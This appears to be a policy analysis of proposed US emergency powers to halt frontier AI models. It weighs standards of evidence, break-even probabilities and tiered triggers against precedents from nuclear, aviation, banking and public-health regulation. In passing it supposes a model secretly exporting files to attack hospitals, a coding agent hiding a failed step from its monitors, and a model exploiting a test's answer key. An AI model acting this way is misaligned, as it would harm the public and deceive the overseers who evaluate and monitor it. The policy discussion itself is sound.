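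The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An employee could file a confidential incident report as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it. The channel also covers incidents rather than risks. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create federal protection for whistleblowers. AIWI, an advocacy group, supports it but wants it to also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The group also wants courts to be able to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe a company has retaliated.

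The September coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. However, its minimum demands did not include whistleblower protection, which it listed among other measures that deserved attention.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

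OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly looked through the researchers' personal phones and seen that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete themselves.

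The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer the other accusations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies. They say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they say, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press leak about a new model's design.

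Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without evidence that OpenAI has not published. A company needs to protect its secrets, and disappearing messages would worry most security teams. But if the researchers' account is right, OpenAI dismissed people for ordinary contact with the outsiders who were checking its work. Either way, remaining staff may become more reluctant to talk, which is what the researchers say they fear most.

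Whistleblower law would probably have helped them little. They say they were doing their jobs with outside organisations, not warning the government about an emergency, and SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. They asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with such organisations. A secure government channel would serve a different purpose. An employee who used it could not fairly be accused of leaking, and officials would have a permanent record to check.

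### Three ways to act on a warning

Suppose an engineer tells the Commerce Department on a Monday that her company's newest model has been sending large files to servers outside the company. Her report would be the same whether the model had collected stolen passwords and was going to use them to break into a group of hospitals on Thursday, or another team had set up a routine backup without telling her.

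| Rule | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A warning opens an inquiry but not a shutdown | The hospitals are safe only if the department gets the logs, and acts on them, before Thursday | The company loses a few hours finding records |
| A second, independent source must support the warning | An order comes once that source responds, which may be too late | No order, provided the source can tell a backup from a theft |
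| A warning alone supports a 48-hour order | The department blocks the transfers on Monday | The company loses two days of some service for nothing |

An inquiry is the least disruptive of the three, and its value depends on the deadline. If the company has a week to produce its logs, the hospitals will have lost their computers before officials see them. If it has 24 hours, officials can read the logs on Tuesday and issue an order based on what they find. But they may still rely on the company to explain the logs. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into a real alarm and let the test run continue. If the government had asked, they might have said in good faith that there was nothing to worry about.

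The corroboration rule needs a careful definition of "independent". Suppose officials receive 200 warnings, of which 10 are right. A second source supports 8 of the 10 right ones and, by mistake, 19 of the 190 wrong ones. The share of supported warnings that are right is

8 / (8 + 19) ≈ 30%

The share was 5% before the check, though the check also misses two real dangers. But if the second source only repeats the first, it supports all 200, and the share stays at 5%. Something similar happened before the Iraq war, when much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. American analysts knew him mainly through German intelligence reports.

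Two honest sources can also make the same mistake. The company that owns the outside servers could confirm that large files were arriving, but the files might be a backup. Its confirmation would be useful only if it also said who controlled the account. A corroboration rule should therefore require support for the claim that makes the event dangerous, as well as for the event itself.

A short order is most useful if the engineer is right. If she is wrong, the harm depends on the order's scope. Cutting one model's outgoing connections for 48 hours would delay some research, whereas switching off the company's public service could interrupt the work of millions of people. A lone warning should support only the narrower kind of order. Otherwise, a rival or an angry former employee could take a product off the market with one message. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days, which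 is far too long for a warning that nobody has checked. But the bill forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and a 48-hour order would need the same rule to stop officials from renewing it indefinitely.

The rules work better together. Officials could open a 24-hour inquiry in response to any specific warning, and add a narrow 48-hour order if the harm might come before the inquiry ended. A longer or wider order would need independent support. For an intelligence warning, that support could often come from the developer's logs or a new test of the model, so the government might not have to reveal its informant.

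The engineer would need protection in both cases, as long as her suspicion was reasonable. If her company could fire her for reporting what turned out to be a backup, the next engineer to see strange files leaving the network would probably wait to report them until she was certain.

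## How much evidence to require before acting

A statute that lets one engineer's report support a two-day order, but not a six-week one, must define the difference in terms that an official can apply quickly and a judge can check afterwards. American law has several such standards, though their names can be misleading.

### What the legal standards require

"Reasonable grounds" is a low standard. The official must have more than a hunch and needs specific facts that would lead a sensible person to believe the claim, but the belief may still turn out to be wrong. Police need something similar, called probable cause, to arrest someone. Courts have refused to define probable cause as a percentage, though federal judges surveyed in the early 1980s put it a little below 50% on average.

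"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. It is the usual standard in civil lawsuits, where a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad. In an emergency, one kind of mistake may be far worse than the other, so there is no particular reason to set the threshold at 50%.

"Substantial evidence" is a weaker standard than it sounds. The Supreme Court defined it in 1938 as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support a conclusion. Judges use it to review an official's findings, so it does not set how sure the official must be. Suppose two competent experts read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There may well be substantial evidence for both views, and a court would uphold the official's decision whichever expert it relied on.

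The evidence required also depends on what the official has to prove, so legislators who agree on "more likely than not" could still have very different laws in mind. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the workplace safety agency had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. The agency did not have to show that any worker would more likely than not fall ill, and the justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant. If an AI statute required officials to show that a material risk more likely than not existed, they might meet that test when the chance of a disaster was only 2%. If it required them to show that the disaster itself was more likely than not, the chance would have to be over 50%.

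Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must show at a hearing that "adequate evidence supports the order". The House text does not define the phrase. Elsewhere in the bill, anyone who sues an outside assessor for wilful misconduct must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", which means a probability well above 50%, so the drafters knew how to require strong proof and chose not to for these orders.

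The FRONTIER Act's phrase "adequate evidence" also appears in federal contracting rules, which define it as enough to support a reasonable belief that something has happened. An agency can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence while it investigates, but to bar the contractor for years it generally has to show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. A court would probably read the Act's phrase similarly, as a standard close to reasonable grounds.

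### Orders before any harm

Mine inspectors have one of the oldest American powers to act before anyone gets hurt. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected area, except people needed to deal with the problem. The Act defines this as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can fix it.

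The word "could" keeps the standard low. An inspector who finds methane building up near a running machine doesn't have to show that an explosion is probable. The commission that hears mine operators' appeals has declined to require that an accident be at least as likely as not. The operator can appeal, but the miners stay out in the meantime. This low standard is easier to accept because the inspector usually observes the hazard directly, and the order may close only part of one mine until the danger has gone.

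The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also act before a hearing, by making an order to a power plant "immediately effective", if it finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires". The owner can ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The commission has said that evidence is adequate when reasonably trustworthy facts would persuade a cautious person that the charges are true and the order is necessary.

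On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The reactors did not restart until 1989. The commission had solid evidence of the operators' conduct and inferred the danger from it. There had been no accident, and the commission didn't have to show that a meltdown was likely. An AI regulator could similarly infer danger from, for example, proof that a developer had switched off its monitors, even if nobody could estimate the odds of a disaster.

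The leading court decision on acting before harm is *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law covering additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that "will" required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed by two to one, but the full court reversed the panel's decision by five to four.

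Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that something can endanger people even if it never harms them. He also held that danger has no fixed probability threshold, because "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. The EPA could reason from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts". It had no single decisive study, but several imperfect ones on lead in air, dust and children's blood mostly supported the same conclusion. The majority examined these studies at length before upholding the rule, so the decision does not allow an agency to act on a guess.

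In 1977 Congress changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which settled the argument in the EPA's favour. The Washington appeals court would also hear developers' challenges under both July AI bills, directly or on appeal, so its reasoning in *Ethyl* matters a good deal. But the EPA had spent years on its rule and phased it in slowly, so *Ethyl* gives much less support for acting overnight than for acting on incomplete proof.

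### What "imminent" adds

Probability and timing are separate questions. A danger can be very likely but ten years away, or unlikely but only days away. The word "imminent" is meant to address timing, which statutes handle in different ways.

The federal workplace safety law probably has the most useful definition of imminent danger. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before officials could remove it through the law's ordinary enforcement procedures. An emergency is therefore a danger that the normal process is too slow to handle. If an AI regulator needed 60 days to investigate a model and require a repair, a harm expected within 60 days would be imminent, but one expected in two years would not.

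The FRONTIER Act has no such test, and a judge could read "present or impending" to cover a disaster that is years away. The Supreme Court gave that reading some support in 1996, when it held that a hazardous-waste law covering "imminent and substantial endangerment" requires a threat that exists now, although the injury may come later. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that praises the bill, describes the Commerce Department as intervening only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would be weaker than it sounds if "imminent" allows the catastrophe itself to come later.

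Hashim and colleagues noted that under the draft SAFE AI Act, the halting power would start long before most of the ordinary rules. If the Act used the workplace definition of imminence, a harm expected in a year would count as imminent until those rules began, because no ordinary procedure would be ready to deal with it. This odd result might be right, but the drafters ought to choose it deliberately.

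### The break-even probability

How likely must the harm be before an order is worth its cost? Suppose an order costs *C*, whether or not the danger is real. Without the order there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*. The order would avert a share *e* of that loss, because some of the harm may happen anyway. The expected saving is then *p* × *e* × *L*, and the order is worth giving if this exceeds the cost:

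*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, so *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose halting a popular model costs $50 million a day, the feared loss is $10 billion, and an order would prevent half of that loss.

A 14-day order costs 14 × $50 million = $700 million, and it would avert a $5 billion loss if the danger were real. The break-even probability is therefore 0.7 / 5 = 14%. A 45-day order costs $2.25 billion, which raises the break-even probability to 2.25 / 5 = 45%. This table shows the break-even probabilities for larger and smaller feared losses.

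| Length of order | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 14 days | Never worth it | 14% | 1.4% |
| 45 days | Never worth it | 45% | 4.5% |
| 90 days | Never worth it | 90% | 9% |

The first column shows that a loss at the FRONTIER Act's threshold, $1 billion in property damage, justifies only a short shutdown. On these figures, an order that averts half of that loss saves $500 million, and ten days of shutdown would cost the same amount. A longer shutdown would not be justified even if the government were certain of the danger. For a full shutdown, it therefore makes sense that the bill covers only very large harms.

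Requiring strong evidence makes less sense for a cheap order. If blocking one risky feature costs $1 million a day, a 14-day order against the same $1 billion loss breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2.8%. How much an order blocks therefore matters as much as how long it lasts.

Using the formula requires putting a money value on deaths. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so 50 deaths come to about $650 million. Many people would give a mass killing more weight than that, and a legislature is entitled to do the same. A higher value raises *L* and lowers the amount of evidence required for an order.

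The harm a shutdown would cause is also uncertain. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) said that the AI Kill Switch Act raised concerns about business continuity. The daily harm may be small if customers can switch to another model within an hour, but it won't be small if a hospital's scheduling system stops working.

### What a positive finding is worth

The formula uses a probability, but officials will usually have a test result instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of the models officials examine are dangerous. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

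Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, but the test wrongly flags 5% of those, or 495. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore much lower than most people expect from a test that is right at least nine times in ten.

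A second test, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, changes the picture. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models, and only about 25 of the 495 safe ones:

81 / (81 + 24.75) ≈ 77%

After one positive result, the probability is just above the 14% break-even for a 14-day order but far below the 45% break-even for a 45-day order. After two, it is high enough to justify the 45-day order but not a 90-day order. On the same assumptions, a third positive result would raise it to about 98%.

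About 85 of every 100 orders based on a single positive would be false alarms, but the policy could still be worth having if the orders were short. At 14 days each, the 100 orders would cost $70 billion and avert about $77 billion in losses. At 45 days each, they would cost $225 billion and avert no more. Legislators who want officials to act early should expect many false alarms. A Secretary could be following the best available rule and still be wrong five times out of six, which would look like incompetence.

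Officials don't have to choose the full length at the start. They could halt a model for 14 days after one positive, run the second test in that time, and extend the order to 45 days only if the second test is positive too. About 18% of flagged models would fail again, so the average order would last

14 + 0.18 × 31 ≈ 20 days

compared with 45 days if they committed themselves at once. Among the models that passed the second test, the chance of danger would be down to about 2%. The price is that the second test would wrongly clear nine of the 90 dangerous models that the first had caught.

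### Where the arithmetic fails

Nobody knows whether 1% is the true share of frontier models that are dangerous, because no one has examined thousands of them and later learned which were. If the true share were 0.1%, one positive result would mean a probability of about 2% that the model is dangerous, and two would mean 24%. If it were 5%, the figures would be 49% and 94%. Two officials can therefore reason correctly from the same result and still disagree about whether to act, because one believes that dangerous models are rare and the other believes they are fairly common.

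Independence is also hard to achieve, because two evaluators may use similar tasks, or the model may have found the same answer key in both tests. Suppose the tests share a flaw, so that half of the safe models wrongly flagged by the first are also flagged by the second. Then 81 / (81 + 247.5), or about 25%, of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, instead of 77%. A statute that requires "two evaluations" without specifying how they must differ could add very little evidence for the extra time.

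The break-even table also assumes that an order of any length averts half the loss. That assumption fits a single attack expected in the next few days. If the danger is spread evenly over 90 days, a 14-day order averts about 16% of the loss and a 45-day order averts 50%. Both then break even at 45%, so by this measure the shorter order no longer needs less evidence. A short order still gives the government a chance to learn something and stop, but most of that advantage disappears if nobody uses the 14 days to run another test.

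The formula stops being useful when the possible loss is very large. With *L* at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the 45-day order breaks even if the chance of that loss is about one in 22,000. No evaluator can tell a risk that small from no risk. If *L* is human extinction and one treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any order. But halting a model also has some small chance of contributing to such a disaster, for example by taking a defensive tool away from the people guarding a power grid, and the formula cannot compare two infinite losses. A statute can avoid these problems by requiring some evidence about the particular model, however large the feared loss.

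### Provisional and final orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act builds much of this reasoning into its procedure. It allows a provisional order on "a preliminary determination" but requires the full written finding for a final order.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It lapses after 45 days at the latest, on 15 April. If the developer applies for a hearing on 2 March, the Secretary has until 1 April to decide, and the order lapses seven days after the decision. A developer that applies quickly can therefore bring the end of the order forward by a week, to 8 April. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. A final order issued on 15 April runs for 90 days, until 14 July.

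He can then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, but each renewal needs a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". He can't rely only on the test that worried him in February. This is a good rule, because by July the developer may have repaired the model or somebody may have shown that the test was faulty.

The developer can ask the Secretary to rescind an order before it lapses, and he must answer within 14 days. He must lift the order if the developer has met its conditions, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. The 45 or 90 days in the cost calculation are therefore a maximum.

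The bill is less precise about how strong the evidence must be. Provisional and final orders differ in how thoroughly the Secretary must explain them, but the final order, which lasts longer, does not require the danger to be any more probable. The Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing on the provisional order. A renewal brings no new hearing, and the bill does not specify who has to prove what when a developer applies for rescission. An order could therefore continue into a second year with less debate over the evidence than there was in its first month.

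Congress could fix this by borrowing from the contracting rules. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on adequate evidence, but would have to show at a hearing that the danger was more likely than not before making the order final or renewing it. The statute would also have to define "the danger", since it is much easier to show that some material risk probably exists than that a catastrophe will probably happen.

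The duty to attach a technical assessment to a final order also has a loophole. It applies only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, and the emergency section does not require him to publish any. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer.

A larger gap is that the courts may never review a provisional order. Except on constitutional claims, they have to wait for a final order, and the Secretary can let a provisional order lapse without issuing one. A developer could lose its main product for six weeks, at a cost of $2.25 billion on the invented figures, and never get a ruling on whether the government had any evidence. The ban on repeating a provisional order without materially different facts limits the damage. A time-limited right to seek review after a lapse would do more, and would not hinder the government during the emergency.

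Another part of the bill contains a version of the break-even test. Outside assessors must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The emergency section does not require the Secretary to make that comparison, though he would be free to. He can also limit an order to particular users, or to versions of the model that lack a named safeguard. Adding a sentence that requires him to choose the least burdensome order that deals with the danger would make it harder to impose a full halt out of habit.

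### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the same aircraft on different days after the same two crashes. The case clearly shows how different standards of evidence affect when regulators act.

Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA told pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime. That averages one every three years, and the fleet was still small, so waiting a few months for the software may have looked tolerable.

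On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another new MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 on board.

| Date in 2019 | Regulator | Evidence behind the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Two new aircraft of one model, both lost soon after take-off |
| 12 March | Britain and the EU | The same pattern, with no recorder data to rule out a common cause |
| 13 March | Canada | Satellite tracking that showed similar flight paths |
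| 13 March, later that day | United States | Refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage |

The European regulator said in its directive that similar causes could not be excluded for the two crashes. On the same day, the acting head of the FAA said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The Europeans acted because nobody could show that the aircraft was safe, while the Americans waited for evidence connecting the crashes.

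The pattern was stronger evidence than the FAA's statement suggests. Airlines had flown the MAX roughly half a million times. If it had been as safe as other modern jets, with perhaps one fatal crash in five million flights, the expected number of crashes by then would have been 0.1. The chance of two or more would have been

1 − exp(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

or about one in 200. This isn't the probability that the MAX was safe, and the two crashes could have had unrelated causes. But a coincidence that rare should have moved a regulator a long way on the first day, before anyone had opened a flight recorder.

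Ethiopia's preliminary report, on 4 April, showed that the same software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. A 45-day order issued on 11 March would still have had three weeks to run, so regulators who acted on the pattern alone could have had proper proof to justify a longer grounding before the order expired. The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020, and by then the case for doing so rested on more than the pattern.

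No third aircraft crashed during the FAA's three-day delay after the second crash. Waiting after the first crash did far more harm, because the second came less than five months later. The agency had a written estimate of many deaths, but the estimate spread them over decades, and the agency planned to deal with the danger through an ordinary repair.

AI regulators would have a harder job than any of these agencies. Aviation regulators can compare a new aircraft's crash rate with decades of data, but nothing similar exists for frontier models. Airlines could also move some passengers to other planes, which limited the harm a mistaken grounding could do in a few days.

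### Precaution and strict proof

People who favour precaution would let officials who can't rule out a catastrophe halt a model, and would require the developer to show that it is safe. They can cite Europe's decision to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. They can also argue that the developer should bear the consequences when the evidence is thin, because it knows far more about its model than the government does.

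Those who would halt a model on limited evidence have to explain what evidence would clear it. Boeing had a specific repair to make, and its regulator could test it, but nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose AI system can't cause a disaster. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent senators a letter asking for binding standards, which said the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic" risks. The groups weren't describing a trigger, but if the Secretary accepted that sentence as a finding, every frontier model might meet the FRONTIER Act's test at once, and he would have to choose which to halt on some other ground. After the June order against Anthropic, few developers would trust him to choose fairly.

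People who favour strict proof would require officials to show that serious harm is more likely than not, and preferably to explain how it would happen. They point out that a Secretary who wants to halt a model can always find an expert to put the danger at 15%. Nobody can prove such a figure wrong, and a formula that uses it will make a guess look like a calculation. This objection is serious, and the break-even formula does not resolve it.

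A strict standard of proof is difficult to meet in time because convincing proof of an AI disaster may not exist until the disaster has begun. With the invented figures, a two-day halt to prevent a $10 billion loss is worth ordering if the chance of that loss is 2%. Under the strict standard, the official would have to let the model run even if the chance were 40%. A risk trigger with that standard would often work like an occurrence trigger, and a government that wanted an occurrence trigger could write one explicitly.

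Precaution is easier to justify when an order lasts only a few days, provided that officials have specific evidence about the model and use the time to test it. An order lasting months should require stronger evidence, because by then the government has had time to look for it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order fits neither case well. Fourteen days would be easier to defend, with an extension to 45 if a second, properly independent test also found the danger.

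Compensating developers for false alarms might narrow the disagreement further. The emergency section gives them nothing in that case, so the government can impose billions in losses at no cost to itself. If it had to cover part of those losses, supporters of strict proof would have less reason to resist early orders, and officials would have a reason to keep the orders short. But a Secretary worried about the budget might also hesitate in a real emergency, so the money would have to come from a fund outside the department.

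## Tiered triggers

A statute with tiered triggers sets the strongest order an official may give at each level of danger and evidence. For example, one alarming test result might permit an order to produce records, while two independent ones might permit a halt. A 14-day order that officials may extend to 45 days only after a second bad test is a simple version of this approach.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, has a single trigger. Once a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order any proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. If a coding agent hid a failed step from its monitors, the Secretary could order a shutdown immediately, and the developer would have to persuade a judge later that this was excessive. Under a tiered statute, the Secretary would have no power to order a shutdown here, and the developer could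 prove this by citing the statute.

Tiers can also give officials powers they would otherwise lack. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can't order even a slight slowdown before an incident, however good the evidence that one is coming. A low tier could allow such an order.

The drawback of tiers is that they reduce two separate things, the size of the danger and the strength of the evidence, to a single number. Weak evidence of a huge attack may justify the same order as strong evidence of a small one. The break-even calculation can compare the two cases in principle, but an official in a hurry needs a list, so the drafters have to decide beforehand which combinations of danger and evidence belong in the same tier.

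### The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill's lead sponsor, Lieu, says it is already graduated. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he complained that in June the government had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He described his bill's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

The House of Representatives text does list five graduated measures:

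- throttling, which means slowing the model or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

Throttling works against attacks that need volume. An automated attack of 500,000 requests takes about three days at two requests a second, but almost a year at one a minute. Throttling does very little against someone who needs only ten answers about a nerve agent, because even at one request a minute he would have them in ten minutes.

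Disabling a capability is easy if it depends on a separate tool, such as a web browser. A skill like hacking is part of the model itself, so the developer would have to add a filter. That filter will also block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter did after the June order.

Reverting to an earlier version could keep a hospital's scheduling system running while engineers examine the new one. But somebody has to keep the old version ready, and it may have the same fault. In June, reverting would probably not have removed whatever danger the government saw, since much weaker models could write the same exploit.

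The five measures appear only as an option in the rules on shutdown equipment, for use when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. The clause on orders refers to a different list of actions. The Secretary could therefore make a company install a throttle, but could not order the company to use it until something had gone wrong. The word "proportionate" does not require him to try a milder measure first.

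The bill's supporters also disagree about when the government could order a shutdown. In a July release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said it could do so "when a serious incident occurs", which is roughly right. Another endorser said it could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", which the order clause does not allow. Moving the list of graduated measures into the order clause, with a condition for each, would make Lieu's description accurate.

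### The four nuclear emergency classes

American nuclear plants have used tiered emergency classes for decades. NRC's *Emergency Classification*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives four. An Unusual Event may have reduced the plant's safety, and it puts staff on notice. An Alert means an actual or possible substantial loss of safety, and it brings in emergency personnel. In a Site Area Emergency, equipment that protects the public has failed or probably will, so the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts. A General Emergency involves severe damage to the reactor core or loss of physical control of the plant, and it starts preplanned measures to protect the public.

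Plant staff choose the class mainly by comparing instrument readings with thresholds the plant set beforehand. Plants have had such thresholds since at least 1975, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, publishes a model set in which the top three classes start at radiation doses of 10, 100 and 1,000 millirem outside the site (NEI, 2012).

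Staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once readings show that the plant has crossed a threshold, and they may not delay the declaration while they try to fix the problem. They declare the highest class whose threshold the plant meets, even if they never declared the lower ones. If they expect the plant to cross a threshold very soon, they act as though it already has. The person in charge can also declare an emergency using their own judgment when no listed threshold fits.

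All of this worked well at the North Anna plant in Virginia on 23 August 2011. An earthquake struck at 1:51 pm and cut off the plant's outside power. At 2:03 plant staff declared an Alert on their own judgment, without waiting for the seismic data. Operations Support Services' *2011 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2012), a consultancy's annual count, reports that the shaking turned out to exceed the plant's design limits.

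Plants declared 50 Unusual Events and 12 Alerts that year, but only two Site Area Emergencies in the decade to 2011. By 2020 the annual total had fallen to nine, all Unusual Events, compared with a benchmark of about 33. Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021) attributes the fall to better thresholds. Plants later withdrew two of the nine declarations. One was for smoke from an overheated transformer, which staff had mistaken for a fire, and the other was for a helicopter that hovered over the Monticello plant for ten minutes while inspecting power lines.

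Those false alarms did almost no harm, because declaring an Unusual Event does not stop a reactor. Monticello ran at full power throughout. The classes determine how people prepare, and the commission uses separate powers to shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that staff can classify events quickly, but it shows little about whether a tiered system restrains officials who want to shut something down.

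### The capital ladder for failing banks

The American banking ladder does restrict companies. Before Congress created it in 1991, regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with banks. In its 1991 report *Bank Supervision*, the Government Accountability Office examined 72 cases from that period and found that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37 of them. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action.

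The resulting law, known as prompt corrective action, sorts banks into categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank would have left after paying its debts. *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives several ratios for each category. The simplest compares capital with total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
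|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | Some limits on how it attracts deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | No dividends, limited growth, and a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | The regulator must take at least one further measure, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
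| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, on a slightly broader measure of capital | The regulator must normally close or sell the bank within 90 days |

The law combines automatic steps with discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, an undercapitalized bank loses the right to pay dividends, whether or not the regulator agrees. One category lower, the regulator must act but can choose measures from a list. It must use three specific measures on that list unless it finds that they would not serve the law's purpose.

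For years the ladder seemed to work. The number of banks in the three lowest categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though GAO gave part of the credit to a strong economy. Then more than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that failed after going through the process for lack of capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through it. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies that found the average loss rate was higher after the ladder was introduced than before.

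The main fault was that the categories were based on capital, which is the last thing to fall when a bank gets into trouble. Its loans go bad first and its earnings suffer next, so by the time a bank reached the third category it was often beyond saving. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed in March 2023. Regulators had known of problems there and at Signature Bank since 2018 but had taken no enforcement action, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

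### The World Health Organization's alerts

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a different mistake with influenza. The top two phases of its six-phase 2009 alert scale depended on where the virus was spreading, not on how ill people became. Phase 5 meant sustained spread in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant similar outbreaks in a second region.

The WHO raised its pandemic alert from phase 3 to phase 5 in the last week of April 2009 in response to a new H1N1 virus. It declared phase 6, the top phase, on 11 June, while describing the pandemic's severity as moderate. Several European governments had contracts committing them to buy vaccine once the WHO declared phase 6, and they ended up with millions of doses they didn't need. Later estimates put deaths in the first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000, similar to ordinary seasonal flu, although more of the victims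 were young.

An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg reviewed the response in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO, but criticized the phases as too complex and called for a measure of severity. In 2013 the WHO cut the six phases to four and told countries to base their own measures on local risk. It later published a method for rating a flu pandemic separately on how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains health services.

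The WHO also used to have a single formal alert for all kinds of disease, the public health emergency of international concern. On 23 January 2020 its advisers were split over whether the new coronavirus qualified, and they asked the organisation to consider an intermediate level. The WHO declared the emergency a week later. Amendments adopted in 2024 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect for most countries in September 2025. It requires wide spread (or a high risk of it), overwhelmed health systems, and serious social or economic disruption. A higher level does not help with doubtful cases like the one that divided the advisers in January 2020.

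### What carries over to AI

The nuclear rules about procedure would suit AI well because they don't depend on measuring radiation. Officials could start at the highest tier the evidence meets, treat an imminent event as one that has happened, and keep a clause that lets them use their judgment about dangers nobody listed.

The thresholds themselves are much harder to copy. A dose in millirem has an established connection to harm, and any trained person with a working instrument will get about the same reading. AI has no equivalent quantity. Evaluation scores are the closest substitute, but they depend on the tasks and on the testers' effort, and some tests are already too easy for the best models.

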